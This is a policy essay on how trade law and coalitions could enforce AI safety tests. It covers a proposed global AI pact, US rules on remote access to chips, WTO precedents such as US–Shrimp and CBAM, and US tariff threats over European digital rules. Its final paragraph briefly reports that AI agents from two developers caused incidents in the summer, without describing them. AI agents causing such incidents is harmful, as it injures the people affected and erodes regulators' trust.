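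The EU renewed its push for a global AI pact in November 2026 after failing to win over President Trump, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in that month's midterm elections, and voter surveys suggest that concerns about AI and data centres were part of the reason. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, sees the new Congress as an opening for talks on worldwide rules, though not a quick one. Virkkunen said that Brussels was also pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

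American participation would add a very large market to m, and the government most able to support leading developers in refusing would enforce the rules instead. If m rose to 50 and e stayed at 0.3, refusing would cost a developer 35, so its government would have to pay more than 22 to make refusal worthwhile. For American developers, the tests would become domestic law, and they could no longer refuse.

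Congress cannot bring this about by itself. The president negotiates treaties and can veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The new Congress could hold hearings, attach conditions to spending and prepare legislation, but a binding American commitment before 2029 would probably need Trump's agreement or an unusually large majority in Congress.

Uuk's summary mentions no trade penalty in the EU's plan, and a pact without one would face the problem that Nordhaus and Barrett describe, since each state would gain by letting the others bear the cost. In their open letter, Pour Demain and other groups also ask EU leaders to back a Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. Such a board could help governments agree on tests, but without penalties it would do little about a state that pays its developers to refuse them.

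### The American chip rule and countries that tolerate evasion

The United States has threatened trade penalties for a different purpose. Commerce's chip rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting advanced American chips in other countries. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* and The Vanguard USA (2026) both report that Commerce will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and consider measures that include import restrictions. Neither quotes the rule's passage on import restrictions or reports which imports they might cover, and BIS (2026) did not mention them when it announced the rule. It is safest to treat the restrictions as a warning, with no procedure for imposing them yet.

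The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres already providing Chinese companies with computing power above its limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Much of the rule's detail is meant to prevent evasion. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting its Chinese customers between sites. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company. An exporter cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into foreign-made equipment. If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the exporter knows the use is forbidden. The EU's carbon charge similarly applies unfavourable default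 values when data is missing.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce thinks the risk of diversion is high. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports, and Commerce can add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Officials will decide each application partly on how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement, Asianet Newsable reports. This resembles country certification, except that a single state sets the standard and judges whether others meet it.

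For Chinese developers, though, the rule is closer to a ban than an access condition, because they cannot qualify for more computing power by testing their models. The rule therefore gives them no reason to make their models safer. The import threat targets the governments of countries that host data centres, and in the coalition model it would lower e.

Whether such a threat works depends on how much a host country sells to the United States and whether its government believes the threat. Suppose a country earns 2 a year from data centres that serve Chinese companies and exports goods worth 40 to the United States. If import restrictions cost it a tenth of those exports, it would lose 4. It would therefore stop tolerating evasion only if it thought restrictions were more likely than not. A country that exports little to the United States could ignore the threat. A coalition that wanted to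 enforce AI safety tests could make the same kind of threat against governments that harbour resellers, and the threat would need to be just as credible.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised "necessary measures", VOA reports. The rule may also be open to challenge in American courts. BIS used to class cloud computing as a service outside its controls, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bill has not become law, so it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. A host government that expects American courts to strike down the controls has less reason to fear the penalties that enforce them.

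## Would trade law allow such measures, and would other states retaliate?

A government that thinks an access condition unfairly shuts out its developers can complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreements limit how its 166 members treat one another's goods and services. It can also retaliate with tariffs without waiting for a ruling. Since 2025, tariffs have been the more serious threat.

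### Goods, services and downloaded models

A car with AI inside is a good, so the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) applies to it, along with the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which governs product requirements such as safety tests. A developer that answers requests through an API supplies a service, so the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies instead.

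GATS gives governments more freedom. Each member promises market access, and equal treatment with domestic suppliers, only for the services on its own list. A member that left medical services off its list could probably bar a foreign AI system that diagnoses skin cancer, even if it had opened its market to "data processing", because the service as a whole is medical. The rules can still cover AI, even though most lists date from the 1990s and do not mention it. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest court, held that China's promise on the distribution of sound recordings included electronic distribution.

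Published model weights are the hardest case to classify as a good or a service. No provider answers users' requests, and the file resembles software that once arrived on a disc, which customs officers treated as a good. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that classifying generative AI as goods in general is untenable and analyses it as a service. *The WTO Disciplines and Trade in Products Powered by Artificial Intelligence* holds that existing rules cover AI products whether they are goods or services.

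### The legal tests

The most basic WTO rules require a member to treat suppliers from different member countries alike, and to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones. For services, the second duty applies only where the member has promised it. A national measure can break these rules without mentioning nationality, for instance by setting a revenue threshold that only foreign developers reach.

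GATT also forbids import bans and quotas. A safety requirement that applies equally to domestic and imported cars counts as internal regulation, even if customs officers enforce it at the port. For services on a member's list, a complete ban counts as a quota of zero.

Under the TBT agreement, a product requirement must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or preventing deception. The complaining country usually has to point to a less restrictive rule that would achieve the same aim. A requirement based on an international standard is presumed to meet this test unless shown otherwise, but governments have not agreed on such a standard for dangerous abilities in AI models.

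A measure that fails one of these tests can still be lawful under an exception. GATT has exceptions for human health, public morals and the conservation of natural resources, among others. GATS has no conservation exception but adds one for public order. The regulating state has to show that its measure serves the exception's purpose and that it applies the measure without arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection.

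A dispute over online betting shows how these tests apply to online services. Antigua and Barbuda complained about American laws that stopped its gambling sites from serving Americans. In 2005 the Appellate Body found that the United States had opened its market to gambling services and that its ban amounted to a zero quota. It accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals, but the United States still lost because another federal law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. A state that barred untested foreign chatbots but tolerated an untested domestic one could lose for the same reason.

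The security exception allows a state to do what it considers necessary for its essential security, mainly in war or another "emergency in international relations". A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could review whether such an emergency exists, but the United States maintains that each state decides this for itself. Under the panel's reading, a general worry about dangerous models would probably not qualify, though a worry about a hostile government's control of a model might.

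### Shrimp, turtles and process conditions

Shrimp trawlers drown sea turtles unless their nets have a trapdoor that lets the turtles escape. The United States required its own boats to use this device, and in 1996 it extended a ban on shrimp imports to all countries that it had not certified as protecting turtles in a comparable way. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO.

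Process conditions are hard to defend because they can treat identical products differently, as with shrimp caught with and without the device. A regulator can justify a product condition by pointing to the product. In its 2001 ruling on France's asbestos ban, the Appellate Body held that the health risk counted in deciding whether asbestos and its substitutes were comparable products. The United States could not make that argument about shrimp, and because its measure was an import ban, it needed an exception.

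In October 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the purpose of the American ban. Turtles are a natural resource that can run out, and these species migrate through American waters, so the United States had a stake in how foreigners fished. But it ruled that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. Officials required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, whatever their own conditions. They turned away shrimp caught with the device if it came from an uncertified country. They negotiated a turtle treaty with governments in the Americas but made no serious effort with the four complainants. They also gave some countries three years to adapt and others about four months.

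The United States then agreed to certify programmes that worked as well as its own, and to admit individual shipments from uncertified countries if the fishermen had used the device. It also offered talks and technical help. Malaysia complained again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the import ban with these changes.

A duty to protect model weights against theft raises the same difficulty when the model is imported inside a good. A car's software works the same whether or not its developer guards its servers, so the importing state would probably need an exception. It could argue that a stolen model can be used against its own hospitals from anywhere in the world, and that this connection is at least as close as the one with migrating sea turtles in US–Shrimp. The state has a stronger case when the model is supplied through an API, because governments routinely regulate how service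 suppliers work. For example, they license surgeons based on their training rather than the results of each operation. But tribunals have said little about when two suppliers of a service are comparable, so this advantage is uncertain.

### Three designs

| | Tests for each product | Ban on uncertified countries | Charge on AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules at stake | Equal treatment; no more restrictive than necessary | Equal treatment between countries; no import bans | Equal treatment with domestic suppliers; promises not to levy customs duties |
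| Needs an exception | Probably not | Almost certainly | Not if domestic suppliers pay too |
| Most likely reason to lose | Slow or uneven approvals | Shuts out careful developers | Only foreign suppliers pay |

Testing each product is the easiest design to defend, provided that approvals are quick. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had unlawfully delayed approvals of genetically modified crops. EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) shows that the case was still on the agenda of the WTO's dispute body twenty years later. A regulator that took a year to approve each AI model would come close to banning them, since developers replace their models within months.

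A ban on imports from uncertified countries, as Trager and colleagues propose, resembles the American shrimp ban in its original form. It would exclude even a developer that passed every test if its government lacked a certificate. The aviation precedent gives it little legal support, because GATS does not cover airlines' traffic rights, so a state can ground another country's airlines without meeting these trade-law tests. The Montreal Protocol is more encouraging, since no country ever brought a trade case against its ban on imports from non-members. But nearly every country had joined, so few were left that might have brought one.

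The coalition could fix the design as the United States fixed its shrimp ban, by admitting individual developers from uncertified countries if they passed the tests themselves. That would weaken the pressure from exporters that the plan relies on.

China is already objecting to an EU proposal that would sort suppliers by country. The draft revision of the Cybersecurity Act would let the EU designate countries as cybersecurity concerns, and China raised it at the WTO in May 2026, according to Feng (2026), in *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*. Third World Network reports that China called the draft's "non-technical risks" arbitrary. Suppliers cannot remove such risks by improving their products, so the draft is harder to defend than a test open to all suppliers.

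### Customs duties on electronic transmissions

Until March 2026, a charge on foreign AI services would have conflicted with a promise by WTO members not to impose customs duties on "electronic transmissions". Members first made this promise in 1998 and renewed it roughly every two years, but ministers let it lapse at their meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) explains that the United States wanted an extension of nearly five years, while Brazil and Türkiye would accept only two.

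Members had never agreed what the promise covered. Some developing countries, including India and South Africa, argued that it protected only the transmission, meaning the stream of data, so a state could charge duty on, say, the 20 euros a customer pays a foreign company for a month's use of a chatbot. The EU, Japan and others thought it protected the content as well. No member could have brought a WTO case over a breach of the promise alone, because it was a political declaration outside the agreements that WTO judges enforce.

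Smaller groups have since made the promise among themselves. Jose describes a group of 67 members that is putting an Agreement on Electronic Commerce into effect, with a permanent ban on such duties, and a group of 23 that made a similar commitment from 8 May 2026. Both use the broad definition. According to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026), other members are blocking the 67-member agreement from becoming part of the WTO's rules. In October the United States argued that the WTO's head had no authority even to hold the agreement's official documents, which the EU disputed. That meeting ended without decisions, McLoone reports in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026).

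A state outside these groups can now put a customs duty on foreign AI services without breaking a commitment to all WTO members. In July, *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses* (Ambey 2026) found little sign of countries rushing to impose such duties. To collect one, customs officers would have to decide when a chatbot's answer was imported, what it was worth and which country it came from, though the developer, the servers and the company that adapted the model might be in three different countries.

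A tax on all AI services sold to residents avoids most of these problems. It applies to domestic and foreign suppliers alike, so it is not a customs duty and the lapsed promise never covered it. But it does not distinguish tested models from untested ones. If the state taxed untested models at a higher rate, it would have to show that foreign developers could qualify for the lower rate as easily as domestic ones.

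### Russia's case against the carbon charge

The closest test of a border charge is Russia's complaint about CBAM, the EU's carbon charge on imports. Russia asked for consultations in May 2025, and the EU refused because of the invasion of Ukraine. The EU blocked Russia's first request for a panel in July 2026, but a member can block a request only once. The WTO set up the panel on 25 September, according to EFE's *La OMC crea un panel para dirimir la disputa UE-Rusia*.

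According to Down To Earth's *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*, Russia argues that the reporting rules and certificates discriminate between products by origin, that the certificates amount to a charge above the tariffs the EU promised not to exceed, and that the registration and monitoring requirements restrict imports. Russia also argues that the EU's free permits are an export subsidy, because the EU considers an industry's exports when deciding who qualifies. The EU maintains in its July statement that CBAM is non-discriminatory and complies with WTO rules.

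Magnaghi argues in *The CBAM Regulation and US BCA proposals* that several features of the EU's carbon border charge would breach equal-treatment rules, including the exemption for countries whose carbon markets are part of the EU's or linked to it. The EU would then need an exception to justify the charge, and would have to apply the charge with enough regard for poorer countries. The shrimp ban failed because of how it was applied. The EU's credit for carbon prices paid abroad helps its defence, because foreign producers can benefit even if their governments don't copy the EU's system. Credit for AI tests done abroad would help an AI regulator's defence in the same way.

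Magnaghi also explains that a charge due on importation counts as a border charge, while one due on sale or use inside the country counts as an internal charge. Lawyers still disagree about which kind CBAM is. An AI tax due when a resident buys a subscription would be easier to defend as an internal charge.

The panel may never rule on whether the carbon charge is legal, the issue that matters most to other countries. The EU says it has suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia to protect its essential security, so the panel could decide the case on the security exception alone.

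A losing government could also stop any ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) counts 25 such appeals. The body cannot hear them because the United States refuses to agree to new judges, most recently in September, when it refused for the hundredth time, EFE reports. The EU, China and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, so a Chinese case against European AI rules could produce a final ruling. The United States has not joined, so neither it nor the EU can count on a final ruling against the other.

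### American threats over digital rules

The United States has pressured Europe mostly outside the WTO. On 21 February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations burden American companies. Canada gave way first. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June over Canada's tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due.

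The EU conceded less in its joint statement with the United States on 21 August 2025. It promised not to charge large online services for the network traffic they generate. Both sides promised not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions, and to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The Commission insisted that its digital laws were not part of the deal. Four days later Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules, which he said completely exempted China's largest technology companies.

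The Commission kept enforcing its laws. It fined Google 2.95 billion euros on 5 September for abusing its position in online advertising, and Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301, the American law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. On 5 December the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act. Eleven days later the US trade representative's office named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in America, among them the AI developer Mistral. The State Department then barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the Digital Services Act.

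In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law Trump had used for many of his tariffs does not authorise tariffs. Section 301 remains available but requires an investigation first, so the president cannot carry out a tariff threat as quickly.

The EU has kept the laws that Washington attacked, though it postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a pause in July 2025, so the delay is weak evidence that the threats worked.

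In an older case, the EU retreated further. It tried to charge foreign airlines for the emissions of flights to and from Europe, but limited the charge after sustained pressure from other governments, as Wang (2026) recalls in *When Climate Standards Become Trade Rules*. By contrast, China, India and Brazil have mostly just criticised CBAM. One reason is that only about 4 percent of China's steel exports go to the EU. Governments seem to fight hardest when a rule affects a large part of an industry they care about, which suggests that the United States would resist costly European conditions on its AI developers more than China has resisted CBAM.

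### Do the rules discriminate?

ITIF argues that digital rules written by America's allies fall mainly on American companies and so help Chinese ones. It calculates that American companies have paid 83 percent of all GDPR fines but supply only 10 percent of the EU's imports of information and communications services. The EU has designated five American companies but only one Chinese service as "gatekeepers" with special duties under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. ITIF adds that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours in one year complying with that law.

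However, these laws bind every supplier that meets the same criteria. The companies that hold the most personal data about Europeans are American, so even an impartial regulator would give them most of the fines. A country's share of imports does not measure how much data its companies hold or how often they break the law. Regulators have fined Chinese companies too, including TikTok, which received a 530 million euro fine from Ireland's regulator in May 2025. The AI Act's computing thresholds also apply to European developers.

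ITIF has a stronger argument, which is that regulators can't enforce a law equally against everyone it covers. An American developer with European customers and a Chinese laboratory that only publishes model weights can owe the same duties under the AI Act, but the American company is far more likely to bear the cost of complying. European businesses might then switch to the cheaper, untested model, which would be bad for safety as well as for the American developer.

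This is an argument for enforcing the rules against the companies that host and build on Chinese models, since repealing the rules would leave both models untested. ITIF's figures concern privacy and competition law, so they don't show that American developers have lost customers because of safety tests.

### Who would pay for a ban

When a state excludes a model, the developer loses its sales there and users lose access. Suppose 10 million people each pay 20 euros a month for a model that is worth 35 euros to them, and the best tested alternative has the same price but is worth 30. If they all switch after a ban, each user loses 5 euros of value a month, or 50 million in total, and the tested rivals gain 200 million a month in revenue. If there is no alternative, each user loses 15 euros a month, or 150 million in total.

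A government hears more from the companies that gain than from the users who lose, because each user loses so little. Average losses also understate the harm to people who have no adequate substitute, such as a translator working in a language that only one model handles well. Businesses may pass their higher costs on to customers who have never used the model.

Retaliation spreads the cost of a ban to people with no connection to AI. If the United States answered a European ban with tariffs on European cars and wine, carmakers and vineyards would lose money because of a rule that protects hospitals and banks. Governments choose such targets because the affected industries will lobby against the rule.

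### Telling safety from protection

A rule's exemptions are better evidence of protectionism than its stated purpose, since governments can also justify protectionist rules on safety grounds. In 2009 the United States banned flavoured cigarettes, including clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but exempted menthol ones, which American companies made. The stated aim was to keep young people from smoking, but menthol cigarettes attract them too. The Appellate Body ruled in 2012 that the ban discriminated. An AI rule with a threshold just above the size of the domestic industry's best model would deserve the same suspicion.

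It also matters whether a foreign developer can qualify by making its model safer. A test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks meets this condition if the regulator publishes the method and examines foreign models as quickly as domestic ones. A requirement that foreign developers take a local partner, which Chinese executives report from several regions, does not meet it, because a partner does not make the model less dangerous. The American ban on connected-car software from China and Russia also fails as a safety test because it is based on who controls the software, though it may still be justified as a security measure.

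Accepting equivalent tests done abroad is another sign of good faith, because a regulator that wants to delay competitors has a reason to make them repeat every test.

The AI Act does fairly well by these standards. Its thresholds apply regardless of nationality, and any developer can comply without moving to Europe or taking a partner. Enforcement is its weak point. The AI Office has questioned Chinese companies as well as American ones, but the formal proceedings that Bloomberg expected concern only OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the summer's incidents. If Chinese companies that fail to answer adequately face no further action, ITIF's complaint will be harder to dismiss.
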